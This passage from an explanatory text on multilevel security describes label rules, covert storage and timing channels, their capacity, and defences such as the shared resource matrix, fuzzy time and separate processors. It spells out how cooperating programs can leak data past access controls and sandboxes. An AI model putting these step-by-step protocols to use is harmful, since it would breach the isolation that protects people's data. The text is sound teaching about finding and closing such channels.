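Lipner's other candidate, the high-water mark, lets labels rise automatically. It comes from ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system for an IBM 360 computer that Weissman described in 1969 in *Security controls in the ADEPT-50 time-sharing system*. ADEPT-50 had four ranks and up to sixteen categories, which allows 262,144 levels. It set each job's maximum level from both the user and the terminal. If a user with a Top Secret clearance worked at a Secret terminal, the job's maximum rank was Secret, and it got only the categories that the user and the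 terminal shared.

Within that maximum, the system kept a running record of what the job had opened. If A is the rank of the record and C its set of categories, then opening a file with rank A′ and categories C′ changes the record to

A = max(A, A′) and C = C ∪ C′.

The record starts at the lowest rank with no categories, and it never falls. Any new file the job creates gets the record as its label. If a job opens a file at (Confidential, {logistics}) and then one at (Secret, {satellites}), its next new file is labeled (Secret, {logistics, satellites}), even if it contains nothing sensitive. Weissman called the rule a heuristic and reported that it rarely labeled a file too low but tended to label files created late in a job too high. Later writers call this tendency label creep.

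The high-water mark was also weaker than the star-property because it applied only to new files. For an existing file, Weissman's equations require the job's level to be at least as high as the file's, whether the job is reading or writing. As written, they would have let a Secret job write to an existing Unclassified file if the file's owner allowed it, as with the notes file belonging to the tax program's author.

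A designer could fix this by letting the labels of existing files rise too, so that a file becomes Secret when a Secret process writes to it. But a process could then use the label to send information. Suppose the tax program and its author agree on a file that starts as Unclassified.

1. The program reads one bit of the borrower's income.
2. If the bit is 1, the program writes something in the agreed file, and the system raises the file's label to Secret. If the bit is 0, the program does nothing.
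3. The author tries to open the file. If the system refuses, the bit was 1. If the file opens, the bit was 0.

The system correctly refuses to let the author see anything that a Secret process has written, but the refusal itself reveals the bit. Sixteen such files are enough to send the whole income figure. Saltzer objected to the high-water mark because a program could signal by creating a certain number of files. Both methods work because people at a low level can see the effects of decisions made at a high one. With fixed labels, the system refuses the program's request to write, so the file stays Unclassified and the author can open it whatever the bit was.

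### Programs that may break the rule

Designers who tried to build real systems soon found the star-property too strict. MacKenzie and Pottinger give the example of a print spooler, the program that takes documents from users and queues them for the right printer. To handle Top Secret documents, the spooler has to run at the Top Secret level, but the star-property then prevents it from putting anything in the Secret, Confidential and Unclassified queues, even a document that arrived unclassified. The strict solution would be a separate spooler and queue for every level. Backup programs and network interfaces run into similar trouble because they also handle data at many levels.

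Bell and LaPadula's solution was to exempt a group of trusted subjects from the star-property and apply it only to untrusted ones. The other two properties still apply to all subjects. According to Bell, the idea came out of difficulties with a secure prototype of Unix at MITRE, where the original star-property had proved too simple.

A trusted subject is one that people rely on never to mix information from different levels. The Basic Security Theorem shows that the star-property holds for untrusted subjects but doesn't cover trusted ones, so the designers have to establish separately that each trusted program behaves properly, even under attack. MacKenzie and Pottinger note that these programs therefore belong to the trusted computing base and add to the work of verifying it. The tax program could never qualify as trusted, because only its author has read the code. But it may well pass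 its output to a trusted spooler, and an error in the spooler could then release information that the star-property had protected.

Bell's 1988 version of the model limits the damage that an exempt program can do. It replaces the single current level with two, a maximum level for viewing and a minimum level for altering. For an ordinary program the two are the same. A program that can view up to Secret and alter down to Confidential can move information from Secret files to Confidential ones, but it cannot open Top Secret files or write in Unclassified ones. The designers still have to trust the program to move only the information it should from Secret to Confidential.

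### Writing upwards

The star-property does not prevent a process from altering an object above its level. An Unclassified process may append to a Top Secret file that it cannot read, if the matrix allows it. This does not harm secrecy, and it can be useful, for example when a field office files reports with headquarters. But the process may add false entries. It may also damage existing ones, because appending in the model covers any change made without reading the file. A stranger's program running at the Unclassified level could corrupt the borrower's income records without being able to see them.

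The model provides no protection of this kind within a single level. The tax program may write to any file at (Secret, {payroll}) that the borrower may write to, so it could alter last year's records while correctly calculating this year's tax. The discretionary property does not help, because the program has the borrower's permissions. The model protects information from disclosure and leaves integrity, or protection from improper change, to other rules, such as those Kenneth Biba later obtained by reversing the model's restrictions.

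## How do covert channels carry information past access rules?

In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Millen recalls a 1970s meeting at MITRE about an experimental security kernel for the PDP-11/45 minicomputer. He had just proved that the kernel satisfied the Bell–LaPadula model when its designer, Lee Schiller, explained how a high-level process could signal to a low-level one by using up the disk quota. Millen found this "profoundly disturbing". The proof was correct, but it covered only the files that processes opened, not the amount of free disk space, which the two processes could use to communicate.

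A disk quota limits how much space a group of users may occupy. Suppose the tax program runs at the Secret level and its author's program runs at the Unclassified level, and they share a quota with one block left.

1. To send a 1, the tax program adds a block to one of its own Secret files. To send a 0, it does nothing.
2. The author's program tries to add a block to one of its own Unclassified files.
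3. If the system refuses because the quota is full, the bit was 1. If the request succeeds, the bit was 0.
4. Whichever program took the last block deletes it, and the next round can start.

Each program writes only at its own level, so the star-property allows every request. If the designers had listed the remaining quota as an object, the system could not have reported to an Unclassified program that the quota was full when a Secret program had filled it, and the Unclassified program could not have determined why its request failed.

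Gligor considers it meaningless to ask about covert channels under discretionary rules, because a Trojan horse can copy the data openly there.

### Storage channels and timing channels

The Orange Book divides covert channels into two kinds. In a storage channel, one process writes to a storage location, directly or indirectly, and another reads it. The disk quota is a storage channel because the system keeps a record of the space in use. In a timing channel, one process varies its use of a resource, such as the processor, and another detects the effect on its own response time.

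Gligor keeps the distinction between storage and timing channels only for consistency with the Orange Book and finds no fundamental difference between the two. Both need something that the sender can change and the receiver can detect, even if the change lasts only a moment. They differ in whether the sender and receiver use a clock. In Lampson's protocol with three files, for example, two of the files only signal when a bit is ready and when the receiver has read it. If the sender and receiver instead set and tested the data file at agreed times, the storage channel would become a timing channel, even though the same file would carry the same bits.

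Some channels do not fit either definition well. Millen mentions the disk-arm channel, which Marvin Schaefer identified. The sender requests a block that leaves the disk arm in a particular position. The receiver then requests two blocks, one on each side of that position, and sees which arrives first. The order depends on how long the arm takes to move, but the receiver does not need a clock to observe the order.

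### The upgraded directory

An upgraded directory has a higher security level than the directory that contains it. An Unclassified user might create one to give Secret processes a place to put their files. A Secret process can add and delete files inside it but cannot remove the directory itself, because that would change the Unclassified directory that contains it. An Unclassified process can remove the upgraded directory but cannot look inside.

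On Unix, an attempt to remove a directory fails if the directory contains anything. Gligor shows how two programs can use this.

1. The author's program, at the Unclassified level, creates an upgraded directory at the Secret level.
2. The tax program puts a file in the directory to send a 1, or leaves it empty to send a 0.
3. The author's program tries to remove the directory. If the system refuses, the bit was 1. If the directory disappears, the bit was 0, and the author's program creates it again for the next round.

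This channel is noiseless. Other users cannot access the directory, so the receiver always gets the bit the sender sent. Multics did not have the channel because it let users remove a directory along with everything in it. Unix could adopt the same rule, but existing programs may depend on its refusal to remove a directory that is not empty. The Multics rule also lets an Unclassified process destroy Secret files that it is not allowed to read.

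### Taking turns on the processor

On the systems Gligor describes, processes take turns on the processor, and each turn typically lasts 50 to 1,000 milliseconds. This sharing allows two timing channels, which J. C. Huskamp analysed in 1978. In the first, the sender gives up the processor early, after one length of time for a 0 and another for a 1, and the receiver measures how long it waits for its own turn.

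In the second, the two programs agree on a series of times in advance. At each one, the sender runs if the bit is 1 and sleeps if it is 0. A single processor cannot run both programs at once, so if the receiver can run at the agreed time, the bit was 0.

Adding processors lets the two programs run at the same time, but they can still communicate through their shared path to memory. The receiver times a fixed set of instructions that use memory, which take longer if the sender is using memory too. Giving each processor its own cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data, reduces this interference, but the programs can restore it by using more data than the caches hold.

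Gligor calls these channels fundamental because they appear under any operating-system specification that lets processes share the hardware. The upgraded-directory channel is different, since changing the rules for removing directories would close it.

### Mullen's demonstration

Around 1976, Tom Van Vleck, a Multics developer, told Bob Mullen, a colleague at Honeywell, that timing channels did not matter because they were too slow, noisy and easily clogged. A few days later, as Van Vleck recounts on Multicians, Mullen demonstrated two processes in the terminal room. When somebody typed into one, the other typed out the same text a few seconds later.

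When a process read a page of a file, Multics brought the page into main memory, where other processes could use it too. Mullen's sender signaled by reading or not reading certain pages of a public library file. The receiver then read the same pages and timed each read. A long wait meant a page fault, in which the system had to fetch the page from disk, while a short wait meant the page was already in memory, so the sender had probably read it.

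The demonstration ran at about teletype speed on a large installation at MIT under average load, though Mullen and Van Vleck did not calculate the rate. Typing "trojan horse" into the first process made the second print "trojan horse", with an occasional X where the two had fallen out of sync.

Both processes followed the access rules throughout. A Secret process may read a public file, and an Unclassified process may read the same file and look at the clock. Van Vleck concluded that any dynamically shared resource is a channel, because information can pass between two processes whenever one's actions change any result the other sees, including how long it waits. If the tax program and its author's program instead each had a fixed share of memory that the other could not use, neither could affect the other's page faults, but this would lose the savings that time-sharing was meant to bring.

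Millen points out that, besides a working channel, a spy needs a Trojan horse that can find the sensitive data, encode it and send it over a long period, and a cooperating receiver running on the same machine. Neither program can set off an alarm. Millen reports that for years nobody would say whether anyone had tried this. At a workshop, Bob Morris, a former chief scientist of the US National Computer Security Center, answered "Yes." He gave no details, so his answer shows that somebody had tried to steal data this way but not that the method was common.

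### Keeping in step

As in Lampson's protocol, the sender and receiver usually have to signal to each other as well as pass the data. The Bell–LaPadula rules make part of this easier because they allow information to flow upwards. The low-level receiver can openly write "ready for the next bit" in a file that the high-level sender reads, so only the sender's signals have to be covert. If the programs share a reliable clock, they can also agree on times in advance, as in Huskamp's second channel.

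Gligor also notes that a sender can set several upgraded directories before handing over to the receiver, so the programs exchange signals only once for several bits. An analyst who measures each channel separately can therefore underestimate how much a Trojan horse could send by combining them. The Orange Book did not require analysts to consider combinations.

### Calculating the capacity

*An Analysis of the Timed Z-channel* (Moskowitz, Greenwald and Kang, 1996) describes a processor that alternates between a queue of high-level jobs and a queue of low-level ones. Suppose that the tax program submits high-level jobs, its author submits low-level ones, and every job takes 10 milliseconds. The author's job finishes in 10 milliseconds if the tax program submits no job and in 20 milliseconds if it does, so the program can send its author a 0 or a 1 by choosing whether to submit one.

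With equal numbers of 0s and 1s, a bit takes 15 milliseconds on average, so the channel carries about 66.7 bits per second. The programs can exceed this rate with a code that uses 0s more often, because a 0 takes half as long to send as a 1.

To find the maximum, count the different messages that take exactly t milliseconds, and call the number N(t). Every message starts with either a 0, which leaves t − 10 milliseconds for the rest, or a 1, which leaves t − 20. Therefore

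N(t) = N(t − 10) + N(t − 20).

| Time in milliseconds | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of messages | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |

The three messages that take 30 milliseconds are 000, 01 and 10. About 5.7 × 10²⁰ different messages take a full second. Choosing one message out of N conveys log₂ N bits, so the programs can send about 69 bits in that second.

The same reasoning works for any two symbols that take times a and b. Over long periods the number of messages grows by a constant factor, x, for each unit of time, so N(t) is close to A·xᵗ for some constant A. Putting this into N(t) = N(t − a) + N(t − b) and dividing both sides by A·xᵗ gives

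x⁻ᵃ + x⁻ᵇ = 1.

The capacity is the limit of log₂ N(t) divided by t as t grows, which is log₂ x. For 10 and 20 milliseconds, with y = x⁻¹⁰, the equation becomes y + y² = 1, whose positive solution is y ≈ 0.618. Since log₂(1/0.618) ≈ 0.694, the channel can carry 0.694 bits every 10 milliseconds, or 69.4 bits per second. In the best code, about 62 per cent of the symbols are 0s. At 69.4 bits per second, the sixteen-bit income figure takes less than a quarter of a second to send.

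More symbols increase the capacity. If the sender could also cause a 30-millisecond wait, the equation would become y + y² + y³ = 1, and the capacity would rise to about 88 bits per second.

### What noise does

The calculation so far assumes that nobody else is using the machine. If another Secret user submits a job while the tax program is sending a 0, the author's program waits 20 milliseconds and records a 1. It cannot record a 0 when the tax program sends a 1, because other people's jobs can only make the wait longer.

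Let p be the probability that a 0 arrives correctly, and let q = 1 − p. Moskowitz and colleagues proved that the capacity is still log₂ x, but x now comes from the equation

p·q^(q/p)·x⁻ᵃ + x⁻ᵇ = 1,

where a is the shorter time. With waits of 10 and 20 milliseconds, it gives the following results.

| Share of 0s that arrive as 1s | Capacity in bits per second | Time to send sixteen bits |
|---|---|---|
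| none | 69.4 | 0.2 seconds |
| half | 18.0 | 0.9 seconds |
| nine in ten | 2.8 | 5.7 seconds |

Even when other users turn nine out of ten 0s into 1s, the programs can send the income figure in about six seconds with a suitable code. The capacity reaches zero only if every 0 arrives as a 1, so that the author's program waits 20 milliseconds whatever the tax program does. Noise can reduce the capacity a great deal, so the point that Multicians credits to Mullen, that noise was "irrelevant to the bandwidth", goes too far. But Mullen was right that a noisy channel could still carry a message.

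Gligor reports that other processes can reduce a covert channel's rate by up to about 75 per cent, but they may not be running when the Trojan horse is. An analyst who wants the channel's maximum rate should therefore ignore the noise from those processes.

### Measured rates on Secure Xenix

In many real channels, the time to send a bit depends on the bit before it. Millen's method for these channels, published in 1989, is to write one counting equation for each state of the channel and solve the equations together. Gligor applies it to Secure Xenix, a version of Unix with mandatory access control, running on an IBM PS/2 model 80.

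One of the channels uses the inode table, a fixed-size table in which the system keeps an entry for each file in use. The sender either fills the table or leaves a space, and the receiver finds out which by trying to open a file. Opening a file takes 12 milliseconds, closing one takes 0.2, and each bit needs two switches between programs, which take 3 milliseconds each.

| Table beforehand | Bit | What the programs do | Milliseconds |
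|---|---|---|---|
| full | 1 | The receiver fails to open a file | 18.0 |
| full | 0 | The sender closes a file, and the receiver opens one and closes it | 18.4 |
| not full | 0 | The receiver opens a file and closes it | 18.2 |
| not full | 1 | The sender opens a file to fill the table, and the receiver fails to open one | 30.0 |

Millen's method gives a capacity of 47.63 bits per second. A simpler formula, which assumes equal numbers of 0s and 1s, gives 47.28. The results are close because only one of the four cases takes much longer than the others.

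Gligor reports a capacity of 0.512 bits per second for the upgraded directory, which is low because removing and creating directories was slow. The simpler formula, which gives the rate for ordinary random bits, yields 0.572. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because capacity is the maximum rate and cannot be lower than a rate the programs can achieve. At either rate, the tax program could leak the income figure in about half a minute.

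Gligor also estimates that a channel based on process identifiers could carry 10 to 500 bits per second on most systems. Many systems number new processes consecutively. The receiver creates two processes, and a gap between their numbers shows that the sender created one in between.

### Channels on today's shared machines

Cloud providers run different customers' programs on the same physical machine. They separate the programs with virtual machines, each with its own operating system, or with containers, which have separate files and processes but share the host's operating-system kernel.

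Mullen's channel still works on such machines. Modern operating systems keep recently read file pages in memory, in the page cache. *Page Cache Attacks* (2019) describes two processes that communicate by reading or not reading one file and use a second file to synchronize. In another version, the receiver is elsewhere on the network and times a web server's responses.

Abudraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage*, tested the method across stronger boundaries. The sender reads one of two pages into the page cache, and the receiver times access to both to find out which. They measured 478 bits per second with no errors between ordinary Docker containers. With gVisor, a Google sandbox that itself handles most requests meant for the operating system, the rate was 357 bits per second in one configuration and 291 in another, where about 2 per cent of the bits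 were wrong. The timing difference also appeared between virtual machines that read their disk images through the host's page cache, but not when they bypassed it.

Background activity made the signal clearer. When up to sixty other programs continuously read large files, pages that were not in the cache took far longer to read, while recently cached pages stayed fast. Abudraham and colleagues measured this wider gap in read times but not the bit rate, so the experiment does not show that the channel is faster on a busy machine.

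Much faster channels use the processor's caches. In *Hello from the Other Side*, Maurice, Weber and colleagues (2017) used a technique called Prime+Probe to send data between two virtual machines on Amazon's EC2 cloud service.

1. The receiver loads its own data into one small section of the cache.
2. To send a 1, the sender loads enough of its own data into the same section to push the receiver's data out. To send a 0, it does nothing.
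3. The receiver reads its data again. A slow read means 1, because the data now has to come from main memory, and a fast read means 0.

The two virtual machines need to share only the cache, not any files or data. The main difficulty was keeping the sender and receiver synchronized. If the receiver is not running when the sender sends a bit, it misses that bit, and all the later ones end up in the wrong position. Ordinary error-correcting codes repair wrong bits but do not handle missing ones well, so Maurice and colleagues added methods from wireless networks, which have similar problems.

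The new channel carried 45.25 kilobytes per second, or about 362,000 bits, without errors. Under very heavy load, the rate stayed between 34.27 and 45.09 kilobytes per second. Xu and colleagues had earlier built a channel between virtual machines without such a protocol. When a third machine added noise, that channel's rate dropped from 215 to 81 bits per second and its error rate rose from about 5 to 28 per cent. The new channel was reliable enough to support SSH, a standard program for logging in to another computer. It could send a million sixteen-bit income figures in about 44 seconds.

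Some newer cache designs would make covert channels faster. *Exploiting Decompression Latency for Covert Channels in Inter-Line-Compressed LLCs* (2026) describes a channel in caches that compress data to save space. Compressed data takes longer to read, and the receiver can detect the delay. The channel reached 2,887 kilobits per second with about 1 per cent of bits wrong, compared with 220 kilobits per second for Prime+Probe on the same system.

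### Spectre and Meltdown

In all these examples, the sender is a Trojan horse that already has permission to read the secret. Attackers can also use a covert channel to obtain data they have no right to read, as in attacks that exploit Spectre and Meltdown, two families of processor vulnerabilities disclosed in January 2018.

They rely on fast processors working ahead. A processor may start executing instructions before it has determined whether the program should reach them, or before it has finished checking whether the program may read the data they use. If the instructions should not have run, the processor discards their results but does not undo their effects on the cache.

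The attacker first gets the processor to read a secret byte ahead of time and use its value to choose which of 256 memory locations to load. The processor then discards the byte, so no program can read it directly. Next, the attacker times a read of each location. The fastest read is from the location the processor loaded, and that location's number is the value of the byte.

In Meltdown, the attacker's own program reads the secret from memory reserved for the operating system. In Spectre, the secret can be read by a legitimate program when the attacker makes the processor execute the wrong instructions in it. That program then becomes the sender, though its author never intended it to. Without a covert channel, the secret would stay inside the processor in both attacks, and the attacker would have no way to get it out.

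### Two programs on separate processors

Giving programs separate hardware removes a channel only if they share no other component. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, placed a sender and a receiver on different graphics processors (GPUs) in one machine. Each GPU had its own memory and caches, and no direct link connected them, but both used the host's main memory through the same memory controller.

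The sender wrote to many different pages of host memory to send a 1 and paused to send a 0. The receiver repeatedly timed reads of its own area of host memory. The programs first exchanged a few known bits so that the receiver could tell a slow read from a fast one. They then communicated at 20 bits per second with almost no errors.

The signal depended mainly on how many different pages the sender used, rather than on how much data it moved. When the sender wrote at a constant 4 gigabytes per second, repeated writes to a small area had little effect on the receiver, but writes spread over a large area clearly slowed the receiver's reads. Song and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the extra work of looking up each page's location, although they inferred this from timings and did not observe the lookups.

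The same measurements can reveal information that nobody is deliberately sending, in which case the channel is a side channel. The receiver could use how long the slowdown lasted to estimate the length of answers from a language model running on the other GPU. This worked only when the model moved data to host memory steadily, and it failed on about a third of new runs.

Song and colleagues also tested GPUs whose traffic went through different memory controllers. Activity on one GPU then changed the other's read time by less than a nanosecond, compared with hundreds of nanoseconds when they shared a controller.

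## Can covert channels be found and closed?

Designers can find many covert channels and close some of them, but no known method is sure to find every channel in a general-purpose computer. *Time Protection* cites a formal proof that seL4, a very small operating-system kernel, has no storage channels in any part of the machine's state that the kernel touches. Timing channels are harder to find and close than storage channels because they come from the hardware as well as the software. Closing either kind can slow the system, reduce its capacity or make it less compatible with existing programs.

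### The shared resource matrix

In 1983 Kemmerer published a systematic way to search for channels such as the shared disk quota. The analyst builds a matrix of every operation the trusted computing base offers to programs and every system attribute those operations can read or change. An R in the matrix means that the operation depends on the attribute, and an M means that the operation can modify it.

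Suppose a system has three operations. A program can append a block to a file, read a file, or check the system's status. If the shared disk quota has no room for a new block, the system refuses the append and turns on a disk-full warning. The status shows whether the warning is on.

| Operation | File contents | Space left in quota | Disk-full warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Append a block | M | R, M | M |
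| Read a file | R | (R) | |
| Show status | | (R) | R |

The entries without brackets come directly from the descriptions of the operations. The analyst adds the bracketed ones after looking for indirect reads, a step called transitive closure. The status command never checks the quota, but it shows the warning, which depends on the quota. Reading a file also indirectly reveals information about the quota, because a missing block means there was no room for it.

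The analyst then examines each column that contains both an R and an M, since one process might change that attribute and another might detect the change. Gligor gives four possible verdicts: the channel is legal, it carries nothing useful, its sender and receiver are the same process, or it is a potential covert channel. File contents are a legal channel in this system, because files have labels and the star-property stops a Secret process from appending to an Unclassified file. The quota and the warning have no labels. A Secret process can change them and an Unclassified process can read them, so both are potential covert channels.

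Finally, the analyst looks for a way to use each potential channel. If programs can also delete blocks, they can use the quota repeatedly. The warning is less useful if only an operator can turn it off, because the two programs can send one bit with it and then have to wait for the operator.

Millen recalls that people preferred this method to the alternatives because they could apply it using only a summary of the system's commands, though he did not recommend relying on a summary alone. The matrix can only be as complete as the description it is based on. For three internal variables in Xenix, Gligor compared a matrix based on the reference manuals with an automated analysis of the source code. The manuals omitted about half of the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another. For timing channels, Gligor considered the method no better than examining each system call in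 turn.

### Following information through a program

Other tools start from a formal specification or the code and work out where each statement sends information. The assignment `a := b` moves information from b to a, so the level of a must dominate the level of b. Information can also flow without a direct copy. After `if v = 1 then w := 5 else w := 6`, anyone who sees w knows whether v was 1, so the level of w must dominate the level of v. The tools combine these conditions for a whole operation and pass them to a theorem prover. If the prover cannot prove a condition, someone has to check by hand for a covert channel.

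Most of the problems these checks flagged were false alarms. Gligor reports that an analysis of SCOMP, a secure system from Honeywell, left 68 conditions unproven. Of these, 14 were covert channels and 54 were false alarms. Another tool, Ina Flow, reported 117 illegal flows in a program of about twenty lines, and all but one were false alarms.

The false alarms arose because many variables inside an operating system have no fixed security level. Gligor gives the example of a variable that describes a message queue in Secure Xenix. The same operation changes and reads it on behalf of processes at every level, so a prover cannot show that information only flows upwards. But the operation first checks whether the process may use that queue, which prevents all the illegal flows. The tool flagged the flow because it did not take this check into account. Gligor describes a later method that takes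 such checks into account, but applying it by hand to Secure Xenix took two programmer-years.

Even without false alarms, these tools would miss some channels. A tool that analyses a specification can find only the channels in that specification, and a significant amount of SCOMP's code, including code for debugging and performance monitoring, had no formal specification. Analysing the source code fills this gap but misses channels in the hardware. None of the tools looked for timing channels, because the specifications did not describe time, and in 1993 Gligor knew of no accepted method for finding all timing channels. Noninterference proofs are meant to show directly that high-level activity has no effect on what low-level users see, but they too cover only what the model of the system includes.

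### Fixed shares

Designers can close a channel by ending the sharing that creates it. If Secret and Unclassified users have separate disk quotas, the tax program can fill its quota without affecting its author's. But one group may run out of space while the other has plenty. How much this matters depends on the resource. According to Gligor, dividing memory between levels can slow a system significantly, but Unix can divide the names of its message queues and similar objects by level with little effect on performance.

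A system can also divide processor time between security levels. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* (Proctor and Neumann, 1992) describes a repeating schedule with a slot for each level. If no Secret process has work to do during the Secret slot, the processor stays idle even if Unclassified processes are waiting.

On a machine with several processors, fixed time slots on each processor would not be enough, because processes can still slow one another through the shared path to memory. Gligor's solution is to run processes at the same time only if they have the same security level. In the worst case, every waiting process has a different level, so all but one processor is idle.

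File locks need another approach, because Unclassified processes can detect when a Secret process has locked an Unclassified file to read it. Proctor and Neumann describe an alternative in which the Secret process reads the file without locking it, then reads it again if another process has written to it in the meantime. Unclassified processes can't detect these reads. But if the file is long and changes often, the Secret process may retry for a long time without success.

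### Delay, noise and fuzzy time

Designers can try to slow down a channel they cannot close. Delays work best for channels that depend on exhausting a resource, such as disk space, because the system needs to delay only the error message. Ordinary programs seldom run out of disk space, so they seldom have to wait.

The delay has to be longer than a simple average suggests. Suppose each round of the disk-quota channel takes 20 milliseconds, so the channel carries 50 bits per second, and the designers add one second to every refusal. A 0 still takes 0.02 seconds, but a 1 now takes 1.02. With equal numbers of 0s and 1s, the rate falls to 1.9 bits per second. The programs can do better with a code in which only about one symbol in eighteen is a 1. By the capacity equation for two symbols of different lengths,

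x^(−0.02) + x^(−1.02) = 1,

and the capacity, log₂ x, is 4.1 bits per second. To reduce it to one bit per second, the designers would have to make each refusal take about 6.2 seconds. The simple average would have suggested two.

Millen describes a blunter solution, a setting that adds a chosen number of milliseconds to every system call. An administrator can use it to lower a channel's rate as far as necessary, but it slows every program on the machine. It also does little about channels through the processor's caches, which programs can use without system calls.

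Adding random noise to a covert channel sometimes barely slows the system. In the process-identifier channel, for example, a gap in the numbering reveals nothing if the system picks unused numbers at random. Gligor expected this to make the channel's rate negligible with hardly any effect on performance. A system can also run artificial processes that make random changes to shared resources, but those processes take processing time away from users.

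Fuzzy time, which Hu proposed in 1991, is a variation on Lipner's virtual time. The system randomises the relation between real time and the time a program sees, so a receiver has trouble telling a short wait from a slightly longer one. Gligor considered fuzzy time practical, reporting a performance loss of 5 to 6 per cent on a VAX computer. A receiver can still average many repetitions of a signal, so fuzzy time slows timing channels without eliminating them.

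### Replies to messages from below

The Bell–LaPadula rules allow an Unclassified office to send reports up to a Secret system at headquarters. The office will want to know that each report has arrived, but an acknowledgement is a message from Secret to Unclassified. A Trojan horse at headquarters could encode data in how long it takes to reply.

Without acknowledgements, the office never knows whether a report got through. Proctor and Neumann mention that reserving enough space at the Secret level for every report that could arrive would make the transfer reliable without a covert channel. No report would then fail for lack of room, so the office would not need acknowledgements. They thought this would be hard to implement and might waste a lot of capacity.

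The NRL Pump, from the US Naval Research Laboratory, is a compromise that reduces the covert channel without closing it. It carries messages reliably from a lower level to a higher one and, Millen explains, adds random delays to the acknowledgements. The office still gets its replies, but their timing reveals less about what is happening at headquarters.

### Auditing

A system can also leave a channel open and record its use, which may deter people from using it. The log has to show which process sent the information and which received it, and distinguish them from processes doing ordinary work.

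Gligor explains that covert channels are difficult to audit because a single operation may send a bit, receive a bit or do something innocent, depending on its arguments and the state of the system. If the log shows only that a program successfully created a file, the auditor cannot tell which of these happened. Standard logs did not record the internal variables that would have helped. Even when auditors can tell that a program used a channel, they may not be able to find out what it leaked, because the program can encrypt the data first.

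Auditing timing channels is even less practical. The sender may do nothing except use the processor or read memory. Recording all such activity would slow the system and produce a log too large to use.

### The Orange Book's rates

The Orange Book suggested how to treat channels of different speeds. Millen and Gligor between them report the following guidelines.

| Rate in bits per second | Suggested treatment |
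|---|---|
| 100 | Regard the rate as high |
| More than 1 | Eliminate the channel if possible, or slow it to 1 or less and audit its use |
| 0.1 to 1 | Eliminate the channel if possible, or audit its use |
| Less than 0.1 | Ignore the channel |

The highest figure came from computer terminals, many of which ran at about 100 bits per second. Millen noted that by 1999 it was hard to think of that rate as fast, since some hardware channels carried thousands of bits per second and were nearly unavoidable. Gligor found no specific policy that justified the two lower figures and thought they should depend on how the system was used. A channel just slow enough to ignore could send the sixteen-bit income figure in less than three minutes.

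Millen also remarks that "there were never any requirements, just guidelines", but Proctor and Neumann write that a system in class B2, the lowest with rules on covert channels, must avoid storage channels faster than one bit per second. The Orange Book passages that Gligor quotes support Millen on the rates. But the book did require developers of B2 systems to search thoroughly for storage channels, determine their maximum rates and provide a means of auditing them. Class B3 extended the search to timing channels, and class A1, the highest, required formal methods. A developer could therefore meet the requirements and still sell a system with known channels.

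### Why designers accepted some leaks

Lampson proposed listing all the channels and blocking each one. The search methods could find more channels, but they could not show that the list was complete, and any new feature or hardware component might add to it. Proctor and Neumann wrote in 1992 that nobody had come close to building a multilevel kernel without covert channels. They added that in a typical design, developers did not even identify many of the slower ones.

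Designers could not control some of the channels they did know about. Removing the channels that Gligor called fundamental requires changing the hardware or how the system shares it.

Designers could have closed other covert channels but had good reasons not to. Closing the upgraded-directory channel in Unix, for example, might have broken existing programs. Closing the page-fault channel that Mullen demonstrated on Multics would have required extra bookkeeping and reading pages from disk even when they were already in memory. Van Vleck accepted that this would be difficult, and Mullen could have used other resources instead of page faults.

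Each of these drawbacks reduces the benefit of sharing a machine. That is a strong argument that a shared, general-purpose system without covert channels would be too slow or too inconvenient to sell, but a weaker argument that every secure system must have covert channels, because designers could build systems that share less.

### Inspecting programs instead

Van Vleck drew a different conclusion from Mullen's demonstration. He argued that if a Secret program can send data down through a timing channel, forbidding it to write the same data to an Unclassified file is inconsistent. He proposed instead that the system check a program's certification as well as its user's permissions, and refuse to run a program at the Secret level if it was certified only for Unclassified use.

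Under this proposal, anyone allowed to create programs at the Secret level could certify a program for that level, and the system would record who certified it. A stricter organisation could leave the decision to a security officer. Van Vleck argued that developers already had to check the kernel for malicious code, and that checking an application for illegal signals should be easier.

That may be true of one application, but an organisation may use hundreds and update them often. Proctor and Neumann wrote that trained people would have to check every program and every change before anyone could be confident that a system had no Trojan horses. The system also could not have compilers or command interpreters, since users could create unchecked programs with them. They thought that such an installation, if one existed, probably ran a single application of modest size. Certification also does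 not help the borrower of the tax program, because its author wants to keep the code private.

### A processor for each level

Proctor and Neumann accepted that a general-purpose processor serving several security levels would always have covert channels. But they argued that a system could be free of them if each level had its own processors and the levels shared only a few simple devices. In their view, adding delay and noise only made a spy wait longer, so most installations should avoid covert channels altogether.

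Completely separate computers would have no channels between them, but people working at the Secret level need to consult Unclassified data. In Proctor and Neumann's design, ordinary work uses single-level disks, and special drives store data for several levels. When an Unclassified file changes, the system copies the new version to one of these special drives, and a process on a Secret processor later reads it and updates the Secret copies. Secret users may see slightly old data, but nothing they do affects the Unclassified side.

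The shared drive must not reveal how busy the Secret processors are. The design divides the drive's time into periods and assigns each period to a level.

1. At the start of an Unclassified period, the drive serves only Unclassified requests.
2. When there are no more of them, the drive serves Secret requests for the rest of the period. It does not go back to Unclassified requests until the next Unclassified period.
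3. Before the period ends, the drive refuses any request that it could not finish in time.
4. It then moves the disk arm to a position fixed in advance.

The Secret level can therefore use time that the Unclassified level does not need, but an Unclassified program gets the same service whether or not the Secret level is busy. The last step prevents a program from signaling by leaving the disk arm in a particular place. However, an Unclassified request may have to wait even when the drive is idle, because serving it early would reveal that the Secret level had nothing to do.

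Proctor and Neumann propose changing the allocation of terminals, tape drives and printers only in response to actions by people. In their example, if three people are logged in at the Secret level and one at the Unclassified level, Secret programs get three quarters of the processor's time. A Trojan horse cannot change these shares because it cannot log anybody in. This works only if the number of people logged in is not secret.

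Unlike a multilevel computer, the design cannot fully automate declassification, reliable messages to a higher level, or changes that keep data consistent across levels. An organisation with hundreds of combinations of ranks and categories would also need too many processors. Proctor and Neumann suggest grouping the levels so that each user is cleared either for everything in a group or for nothing in it. Each group then needs its own processors, and leaks within a group do no harm because everyone who can use its processors is cleared for all its data.

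For the same reason, the design does not give the borrower of the tax program the confinement Lampson wanted. If the program's author is cleared for the same group as the borrower, the income records can leak to the author through any of the processor's channels. To keep the records from everyone else, the borrower would need a separate processor.

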